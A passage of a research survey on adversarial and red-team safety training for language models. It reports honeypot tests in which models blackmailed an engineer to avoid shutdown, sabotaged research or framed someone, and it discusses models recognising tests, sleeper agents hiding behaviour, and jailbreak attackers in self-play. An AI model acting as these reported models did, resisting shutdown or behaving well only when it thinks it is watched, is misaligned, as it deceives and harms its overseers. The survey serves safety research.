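Adversarial training could still work despite this result. The classifier was too small to properly learn even the attacks it was trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted attacks as safe, although most described injuries. Redwood Research also pointed out that a classifier can fail at this task by misunderstanding a sentence. A capable model that blackmails someone has understood the situation, so training it to stop may be easier.

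### Gaps between what a model can do and what its safety training covers

In 2023, researchers proposed a general explanation for failures outside the training data, often called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining gives a model abilities in a very wide range of languages, formats and subjects, while safety training covers a much narrower range. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form well enough to carry it out, even though it was never trained to refuse requests in that form.

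By 2025, developers worried most about the gap between chat and agentic use. Anthropic's Claude 4 models could work as agents, reading email and using other tools. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of the models' safety training was chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to.

The team used honeypot scenarios, which are situations constructed to give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the three main scenarios, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

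Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour: safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have caused it, or safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. They argue that where safety training gives no guidance, the model reverts to habits from pretraining, which included many stories of AIs turning on people. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misbehaviour, which counts against the first two explanations. This evidence is indirect but reasonably consistent.

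### Training on honeypots and training on advice

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

The next version used the same kind of scenario but better responses. To generate them, the team added instructions to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) on topics such as honesty, uncertainty and leaving important decisions to people. It removed these instructions before training, as deliberative alignment does with a safety policy. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but in the new one it explained its ethical reasons more often. In one response, it recognised that a tempting shortcut would mean falsifying records and planned to object through the proper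 channels. Training on the best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30M tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85M tokens | 1% |
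| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3M tokens | 1% |
| Advice, without the rewriting of prompts | Not reported | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | Not reported | 19% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is strong evidence that the responses matter, since the scenarios were of the same kind. When the team cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar. Plausibly, a transcript in which the assistant merely avoids sabotage is compatible with many lessons, some very narrow, and a stated reason rules out some of these. The explanations of attacks that Shen and colleagues added to their refusals may have worked the same way.

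In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma. One user, responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to shut down more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs at length but leaves the final figure to the people who run the grid. The assistant has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to replace it. Even so, 3 million tokens of this data worked about as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

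To make the data, Claude read a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended character and values, and invented a scenario to go with it. It then drafted a prompt, revised it, and answered it with the constitution in context. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to follow the section more closely. Skipping the prompt revision made little difference, but skipping the final rewrite raised the misalignment rate to 19%, so the rewrite accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

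The advice dataset also gave better results than either the small or the large honeypot dataset on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the corrections carried over from chat to agents and from dilemmas the user faces to dilemmas the assistant faces.

There are two reasons to discount this result a little. First, the prompts used to generate the advice data described the general problem, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests, so the data targeted the failure even though it looked nothing like the tests. Second, Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets on the same honeypots, and the best score among many versions is usually partly due to luck.

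Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team (2026) later tried a similar method, training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice conversations and testing it in four different settings. One was a long conversation in which a simulated patient pressed the model to confirm delusions, and another was a blackmail-style agentic test. The model improved in all four, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant.

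The model also learned things nobody had intended. An early dataset contained many examples in which the assistant asked for clarification, and the trained model began to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable alone, but there were too many of them. Red-team corrections carry the same risk, since a reviewer who reads one example at a time won't notice a pattern that runs through thousands. Google DeepMind now has a model read batches of examples, list recurring patterns, and count them across the dataset before training.

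### Stories, documents and unused tools

If the model falls back on habits from pretraining, a developer could try to change those habits. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behaved in line with the constitution made the model misbehave significantly less in the honeypots, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. A much larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates are higher than those in the table because they come from models with much less safety training.

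The team then trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions that had already trained on constitutional documents started ahead of the version that had not, and stayed ahead.

A third experiment is the easiest to apply to red-team data. The team's usual reinforcement-learning prompts contained a harmful request in a chat, with little or no system prompt. The team added tool descriptions and a longer, more varied system prompt to some of them, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request. Mixing in these prompts made the model improve faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant amount. A developer could add descriptions of unneeded tools to existing red-team prompts with almost no effort, and would fill some of the gap in tool use without writing new attacks.

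Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models within Anthropic's training system, and they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat at tasks if its training rewarded it. Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the new methods, never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests, but the team says its audits can't rule out scenarios in which the model would take a catastrophic action.

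### Telling a model how to interpret its corrections

A set of corrections is often compatible with several rules, and documents the model is trained on beforehand may influence which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents explaining an assistant's preferences for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

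Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tried it on a safety problem, using documents that explained why a model should accept being replaced and should not assume that the end justifies the means. They then fine-tuned the models on simple chat and tested them as email agents with an opportunity to do harm.

| Model | No alignment training | Deliberative alignment | Midtraining and chat examples |
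|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chat examples alone came close to these results. The advantage of combining them may shrink with more chat data, though. When the number of chat examples rose from 1,250 to 80,000, examples with written reasoning eventually brought Qwen3-32B close to zero without any midtraining.

The team also compared different ways of writing the rules. Models that had learned five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this most, but adding an equal length of more detailed rules also helped. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2%, respectively.

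Other researchers have found midtraining less dependable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Models read 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules for choosing a crew. They then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the assistant could have been following the charter or minimizing cost. When the charter and cost later favored different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. This rate fell to 13% when 164 of the training examples (2%) showed the assistant choosing the cheapest crew against the charter.

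This is less surprising than it seems, because those 164 examples were the only ones in the final stage that distinguished between the motives. It is still a warning for anyone building a red-team dataset, because a judge's mistakes could easily make bad corrections 2% of the data. If those corrections all favor the same answer to a question that the rest of the data doesn't resolve, they may determine which answer the model learns. Asking the model would not reveal the problem. The two versions of the ship-assigning model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often in conversation.

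Baines and colleagues also tested the fourth premise directly in another experiment, where the final examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and the model had seen the other two only in the documents. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% with the documents and 26% without. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of Python, models became worse at following the undemonstrated rules as they trained on examples of the others. The rules in both settings are fairly arbitrary, so a model that has learned some of them can't work out the rest. Ethical principles may connect different cases better than rules about which crew goes first.

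In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), documents had even less effect. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behaved well, and another on scenarios in which they behaved badly. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar in content to the documents. After reasoning training, the two were indistinguishable on average in agentic tests, and on some tests the model that had read about bad behaviour did better. The experiment left out safety training, so it did not test whether documents help later corrections generalize, which is the main use Li and colleagues propose for them.

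### Good behaviour that spreads between subjects

The broadest evidence that improvements spread beyond the training data comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

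In a stricter version, the 5% contained only health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The team then kept the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. The improvement disappeared on the ten tests used for this comparison. The prompts alone therefore had little effect, and the gains depended on which responses the training rewarded. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they left out the final rewrite.

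The training and the tests differed more in subject than in the behaviour they called for. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis may well become more honest about its code, and the tests measured honesty in several ways. The experiment gives less reason to expect that training on honesty would correct an unrelated failure, such as disclosing an address. The conversations were also difficult cases in general, not ones chosen because this model had failed on them.

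### When it makes sense to train on the failure directly

Training on the failure itself can still make sense. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as a model's weakness to a specific jailbreak, a technique for getting past safety training. If an assistant gives out private information only when someone claims to be an official, that failure is the whole problem. The developer can collect many such claims, pair them with good responses and similar-looking harmless prompts, and train on them. The model doesn't need a deeper understanding of privacy for this to work.

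When it isn't obvious whether a problem is narrow, the developer can check by testing the model on related cases before training. If a model that discloses information to someone claiming to hold an office also discloses it to people posing as a doctor, a relative and an agent's supervisor, the original failure was only one symptom of a broader problem. Kutasov and colleagues saw blackmail as such a symptom, and expected that training on the honeypots would fix the test result but not the broader problem.

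Even a narrow fix needs to be tested with a new search for attacks, because held-out attacks from the original search can make the fix look far more complete than it is, as they did in the Rainbow Teaming experiment.

### Why training on a test spoils it

A honeypot test is useful because it stands in for situations that nobody can test. A model that blackmails an engineer in a fictional company might do other harmful things in a real one, so it is reassuring if the model rarely misbehaves in the test. But training on similar scenarios can make misbehaviour in the test rarer without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, in which case a good result is no longer reassuring about untested situations.

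Suppose a model is equally likely to have a broad flaw or to be sound, and that a flawed model fails 22% of honeypots while a sound one never fails. If the model passes 20 independent honeypots in a row, the probability that it is flawed drops from 50% to 0.7%, because a flawed model would rarely pass all 20. Now suppose the developer has trained the model on scenarios like these, so that even a flawed model fails only 1% of them. The same perfect score then reduces the probability only from 50% to 45%.

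Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways, so the honeypot training may not be the only cause.

A developer can keep a test useful by training on data that doesn't resemble it, as the team did with the advice data. But the test can still influence the model if the developer uses its results to choose between datasets. If a developer makes 30 datasets and keeps the one with the lowest blackmail rate, the blackmail test has influenced the model even though none of its scenarios are in the data. A second test, not used until the end, would give a fairer result.

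### Models that recognise a test

Training on honeypots might also teach a model to recognise honeypots. A model can pass them all by behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test, but this habit would not help in real use.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post about Anthropic's report on that model, offers some evidence for this. Anthropic stopped using honeypot-like training prompts after Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.5 still remarked that it was being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. However, when researchers altered the models' internal activations to suppress the idea of a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more, while Opus 4.5's behavior hardly changed. The post's author tentatively guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of Anthropic's report on a later model, notes that this model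 still talks about being tested, and does so more than other recent Claude models.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied training against scheming, testing whether models would secretly break rules or deliberately underperform. They found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test of alignment, and that this belief affected how often it misbehaved. A low rate of misbehaviour after such training could therefore mean that the model has better motives or that it recognises more tests.

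A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026), traced where this reasoning came from. During training for general abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This was before any safety training, so red-team data can't have caused the increase. Reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model earn reward of any kind, so a developer can't prevent it just by leaving honeypots out of the safety data.

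Later training, including safety training, did not reliably remove o3's reasoning about grading or oversight. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of runs with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. However, the model may have learned to stop writing such reasoning down. A 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour, found that adversarial training can teach a model to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell whether o3 stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

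## Fixed datasets compared with attackers that adapt

An offline dataset stays the same while training changes the model, so its attacks gradually stop being the most effective. Online adversarial training addresses this by having an attacker write new prompts during the run. Researchers who build such systems usually present fixed data as the weaker alternative. Their experiments mostly support this view, but the advantage of online training is smaller than they suggest in their conclusions.

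### Two training objectives

Offline training minimises the model's average loss $\ell$ over attacks from a fixed distribution $Q$. In online adversarial training, the distribution depends on an attacker with parameters $\phi$, which tries to raise the loss that the target model tries to lower:

$$\text{offline: } \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,x)] \qquad\qquad \text{online: } \min_\theta \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\phi}[\ell(\theta,x)]$$

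The second problem is called a min–max game. The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose nine tenths of the attacks in a dataset use tactic A and one tenth use tactic B. One way of training produces a model that fails on 2% of A attacks and 50% of B attacks, which averages 6.8% over the dataset. Another produces a model that fails on 10% of both. The first model is better under the offline objective because its average failure rate is lower. The second is better under the min–max objective because an attacker who is free to choose B would succeed half the time against the first.

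In practice, nobody solves the inner maximisation exactly. The attacker and the target update in turn or together, so the target trains only against the best attacks the attacker has learned so far.

### How a fixed dataset ages

Red teams keep prompts that defeat the current model, and training on those prompts changes the model. In the example, the first model handles nearly all the A attacks, so further training on them teaches it little. The dataset contains few or none of the attacks that would now work. This happened in the Rainbow Teaming experiment, where a model resisted nearly all the held-out prompts from earlier searches, but a new search still broke it. The rejected responses in preference pairs also become outdated, because the trained model would no longer write most of them.

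Old attacks still have some use as training data, because people can keep sending them and a model trained only on new attacks may forget how to handle the old ones.

### Repeated offline rounds

A developer can refresh the data without putting an attacker inside the training run. In each round, an attacker writes prompts against the current model, and the developer freezes them as a dataset and trains the model on it before the next round. Dinan and colleagues did this with crowdworkers as the attackers.

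*MART* (2023) used one language model to attack another. After each round of fine-tuning, the attacker model wrote new prompts for the updated target. Over several rounds, the target's rate of unsafe responses fell by 84.7% according to a reward model, but by only 53.7% according to people. The target may therefore have partly learned to give responses that the reward model rated as safe but people did not.

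*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied repeated rounds to attacks that build up over a conversation. Its attacker plans before each message and can take up to five turns. Each of the three rounds used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The team judged a reply by sampling the rest of the conversation from that point and scoring how it ended. In the address case, a second-turn reply that accepts the user's claim to be an official would score badly if it led the model to disclose the address in the fifth turn.

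The table shows attack success rates against Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. The first row is for the team's own attacker after its third round, and the other two are for published multi-turn methods.

| Attack | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

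The first round produced 61% to 70% of the total improvement. The later rounds clearly helped, but they added more data as well as newer attacks. Guo and colleagues did not test whether three times as much data from the first round would have worked as well. The published methods are also only partly new as tests, because the team based its attacker's starting strategies on existing multi-turn attacks.

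More rounds of training don't protect a model against types of attack that the training attacker never tries. After Zephyr-7B went through three rounds of MART, which uses single messages, MTSA's multi-turn attacker still succeeded 48.5% of the time.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam is the self-play method that Liu and colleagues compared with latent adversarial training. It is fully online, and a single model plays both attacker and target under different instructions:

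1. The program draws a direct prompt from WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 prompts are harmful and half are harmless.
2. For half the prompts of each kind, the model acts as the attacker and rewrites the prompt. It tries to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look harmful. The other prompts go to the target unchanged.
3. The model answers as the target. Each role reasons before it writes, but the other role receives only the finished text.
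4. A classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters using the rewards for both roles. The team normalises the training signal separately for each role so that one model can learn from opposing goals.

The target gains a set amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains or loses a second amount depending on whether it refused a prompt that it should have refused. If both amounts are 1, the target's total reward is:

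| Response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this total, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping the prompt's original intent, and both roles earn a bonus for following the required format. Without the harmless prompts, the target could win every game by refusing.

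Training on these rewards alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the full method adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 30,000 harmless prompts with responses the model wrote before training.

### How much the adaptive attacker added

The main baseline is a target trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives failure rates for Qwen2.5-14B on four sets of adversarial prompts. Both trained versions include the extra SFT. The last column shows the share of self-play's improvement that training on fixed prompts also achieved.

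| Test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Share achieved with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 64% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 70% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 53% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% | About 100% |

On WildJailbreak, training on fixed prompts achieved between 64% and 90% of self-play's improvement across the five models the team trained. The adaptive attacker mattered more without the extra SFT. Without it, Qwen2.5-14B failed on 51.4% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts after training on fixed prompts and 27.2% after self-play, so the fixed prompts achieved about half the gain. But the self-play model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions also fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, compared with 38.1% when training included the SFT.

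The baseline is weaker than a good red-team dataset. Liu and colleagues describe it as static attack data, but their appendix indicates that it contained only direct prompts, with no adversarial rewrites. Some of self-play's advantage could therefore come from training on any adversarial prompts, whether or not the attacker adapts. Self-play also produced 50% more training samples. After offline training on all four parts of WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues' model failed on hardly any of the dataset's adversarial prompts. That model had trained on prompts made the same way as the test prompts, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the choice of fixed data matters.

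Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, ran a closer comparison using their own system, AdvGame. In one version, the attacker rewrote prompts but did not learn to make its attacks more successful. Training against this attacker cut Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 69.6% to 16.6%, while training against one that learned cut it to 8.5%. The attacker that didn't learn therefore achieved 87% of the other's reduction but left about twice as many failures. The difference in remaining failures matters more to a developer whose model is already fairly safe.

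Training against an adaptive target also helps keep an attacker's prompts varied. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed target and sorted about 250 of its attacks by tactic. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. In self-play, where the target trains alongside the attacker, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the attacks. A developer who collects offline data from an attacker trained against a fixed target therefore needs novelty rewards or some other way to keep the attacks varied.

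Self-play training gave little protection against attacks that took several turns. X-Teaming, a method in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, succeeded on 76% to 88% of 50 harmful goals before training and on 62% to 80% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four goals. The attacker in Self-RedTeam writes only single messages, so the target was never trained on conversations. An attacker that adapts within only one format leaves the target untrained on other formats, just as a dataset limited to that format would.

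The extra training time was modest. Without the SFT, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, roughly in line with its use of 50% more samples. With the SFT, the times were about equal for Llama-3.1-8B, at 3 hours 33 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for fixed prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, self-play still took about 15% longer. These times exclude the work of producing the fixed prompts, which developers can reuse for every model they train on them.

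### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove that if self-play between the attacker and target reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the target responds safely to every prompt.

In the idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the target gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score can't be higher than −1. But the target could raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

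The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. A response counts as safe here if the judge scores it at 0 or above, so harmful responses can persist at equilibrium if the judge wrongly scores them as safe.

Training also has to converge, and the team acknowledges that the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training will reach one. A model that still fails on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts has clearly not reached a state where every response is safe.

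The third premise is that a plain refusal scores 0, so the target always has a safe fallback. The proof would work with any refusal score above −1. But with a score of 0, even a target that refuses everything can be at equilibrium, so the theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. This can happen if refusal is the best possible response to some harmful prompt, because an attacker can keep sending that prompt and the target can't improve its score.

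The team tries to connect the theorem to its actual training by treating the extra rewards as constraints on the players. One constraint is that the target must not refuse harmless prompts, which rules out the target that refuses everything. The proof depends on that target, so it would need a different fallback, such as a target that refuses all harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

The proof also assumes that the response to each prompt is fixed. For a model that samples its responses, the same argument guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A target that gave an excellent answer (+1) half the time and a harmful one (−1) the other half would satisfy this. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for letting both sides adapt, but it isn't evidence that a trained model is safe.

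### Other ways to set up the game

AdvGame uses separate models with different goals for the attacker and target. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a target, and that sharing parameters can make the attacker refuse to attack. Liu and colleagues observed such refusals in 25% of sampled attacks from Llama-3.1-8B, but in at most 0.11% of those from the Qwen models.

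AdvGame is also a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker wins when the target treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame's judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them individually. Averaged copies of the models, which change more slowly than the models themselves, write the training examples.

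These last two choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. Using individual scores raised the full system's failure rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 8.5% to 30.8%, and using examples from the latest models instead of the averaged ones raised it to 49.5%. Self-RedTeam's failure rate in the same test was 41.1%, but its runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame's could use 16 GPUs of the same type for up to 48 hours. AdvGame also reduced the share of adversarial harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

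*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model as both attacker and target. Its main addition is a pool of cases in which either role did badly, in effect a small offline dataset that the program keeps up to date. The program replays these cases during training, favouring those with low rewards and those it has seldom replayed, and removes a case once the model handles it well. In online training, the target stops practising against an old tactic once the attacker moves on to a new one, and may forget it. Replaying old cases guards against this.

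Training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 80.4% to 5.5% without the pool and to 2.4% with it. But all 5,000 starting goals were harmful, and the reward did not penalise refusing a harmless request. The trained model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts from OR-Bench. The other defences in that comparison refused more, but the team does not report a rate for the untrained model.

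*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes turns training three separate models, an attacker, a target and a judge. The target receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful answer. Several other models vote on the labels used to train the judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 97.0% to 98.2% accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter judge improved only from 48.2% to 56.2%. Training a judge alongside the other models therefore doesn't guarantee that it becomes good enough to supply their rewards.

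Tan and colleagues also found evidence that a changing target keeps attacks varied. Their attacker had a diversity score of 0.588 when all three models were trained and 0.156 when only the attacker was, even though both versions penalised repetition. The attacker trained alone succeeded more often against a weak model (95.1% compared with 85.4%) but less often against a stronger one (2.8% compared with 6.6%).

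In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract strategies from research papers on getting past safety training. Their attacker started from these varied strategies and then learned from its failed attempts. After its first iteration, it succeeded 73% of the time against a target that was already one of the most robust models available. Further training of the target reduced this to 7%, but the target was trained against this same attacker, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

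### What fixed data still offers

Most of these systems start from fixed data themselves. Liu et al. and Paulus et al. both use WildJailbreak's direct prompts, Safety Self-Play uses its 5,000 goals, and TriPlay-RL uses 200 requests from HarmBench. Their attackers mostly change the form of a request because they have to preserve its content. If the starting prompts include no requests for private addresses, an adaptive attacker is unlikely to invent one, so someone still has to choose the topics.

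A fixed dataset also lets people check the examples before they affect the model. Reviewers can correct the judge's mistakes, remove private information, and look for patterns across many examples, such as the excessive requests for clarification that Google DeepMind found. In an online run, examples are generated during training, so the model may learn from one before anyone reads it. Developers can inspect samples and stop the run if something looks wrong, but they can't approve the whole dataset in advance.

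Fixed data also makes experiments easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues kept the same prompts and changed only the responses, which showed how much the explanations contributed. In online training, changing the responses changes the target model, which changes the attacker's next prompts. Other researchers can also train on the same fixed data and check it for errors. Training on fixed data is still not perfectly repeatable. Liu and colleagues report that results varied more between checkpoints with fixed prompts than with self-play.

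Training on a fixed dataset doesn't require an attacker during training, so the attacks can be produced beforehand on a separate, restricted system. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the model that learns to resist attacks also learns to write them. Liu and colleagues recognise that people could misuse this ability, and suggest using safety classifiers and restricting access to the trained models.

A developer can combine the two approaches by running an adaptive attacker against a copy of the model, saving its prompts, and reviewing them before training the version meant for release. AdvGame's attacker seems strong enough for this. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B on 55.6% of HarmBench's test requests. It succeeded on only 11.3% against the target that had trained with it, so attacks from earlier in the run, when more of them worked, would also be worth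 saving.

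## How the data is used in a safety-critical training pipeline

After saving an attacker's prompts, a developer still has a lot of work to do before training a model on them, and more before anyone should rely on the result. Suppose the assistant in the address case can also search a company's customer database, so an attacker who falsely claims to be an official could get thousands of real addresses. The table shows how each stage of a full pipeline handles this failure.

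| Step | In the address case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The rules say who may receive customer data and what proves identity | Reviewers label the same response differently, and the model learns from contradictory examples |
| Discovery | Red-teamers and attacker models try to get data out | Users or attackers find the failure first |
| Severity ranking | The team fixes database access before rude replies | The easiest failures to find get most of the attention |
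| Diagnosis | The team tries other claims and other kinds of data | The training data corrects the wrong feature of the prompt |
| Variants | A model writes hundreds of related prompts | The model may learn to refuse only one prompt |
| Responses | Attacks get refusals with a legitimate route, and look-alike harmless prompts get answers | The model copies poor responses or refuses genuine staff |
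| Split | Every claim to be a relative goes into the test set | Near-copies of the training data make the test too easy |
| Mixing | The team adds ordinary conversations | The model loses other abilities |
| Training | The team updates the model on the mixture | The developer knows about the failure but still has it |
| Renewed attack | Red-teamers attack the new model from scratch | The team mistakes resistance to old attacks for resistance to new ones |
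| Release decision | Someone outside the training team compares the results with limits set in advance | The schedule decides |
| Monitoring | The company watches for unusual database searches | A new attack keeps working until somebody complains |

Microsoft described an early version of this loop, which it calls a "break-fix" cycle, in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). A training team prepared safety data, mixed it with general preference data, trained small language models on the mixture and used automated tests to pick release candidates. A separate red team then attacked the candidates, and its findings helped determine what data the training team made next. The red team's harm categories came from company policy and did not have to match those in the training data. This is a good arrangement because people who build a dataset tend to test for the harms they had in mind when building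 it.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to prompts that the red team had used. The red team's findings had guided the training, so this figure partly measures how well the models handled failures that Microsoft already knew about. The three Phi-3 models still refused 12% to 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Red-teamers could still get harmful content from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by role-playing over several turns.

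### From one failure to a dataset

A red team usually finds more failures than a developer can fix at once. The developer can roughly rank them by multiplying how often each failure occurs by how much harm it does. If rude replies occur 60 times per 100,000 conversations and database leaks 0.1 times, but a leak does 10,000 times as much harm, the leaks do about 17 times as much harm in total, and more if attackers cause them on purpose.

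By 2026, language models could do most of the work that follows. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a failure and guesses why the prompt worked. It then proposes other hypotheses, each differing from an earlier one in at most two ways, and generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts for each hypothesis. It uses the target model's failure rates on earlier prompts to choose the next hypotheses. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses give 1,000 to 1,200 prompts of each kind.

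In the address case, if the model failed on many prompts that included a claim of authority but on few that included only a second request, the developer would have evidence that the claim caused the failures and a set of variants to train on.

The agent keeps about a tenth of the hypotheses out of training and uses their prompts as the final test. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts instead would be a much weaker test, because each hypothesis has 20 prompts, and nearly every test prompt would have similar prompts from the same hypothesis in the training data. But holding out five or six hypotheses leaves only 100 to 120 harmful test prompts, so a single failure changes the measured failure rate by almost a percentage point.

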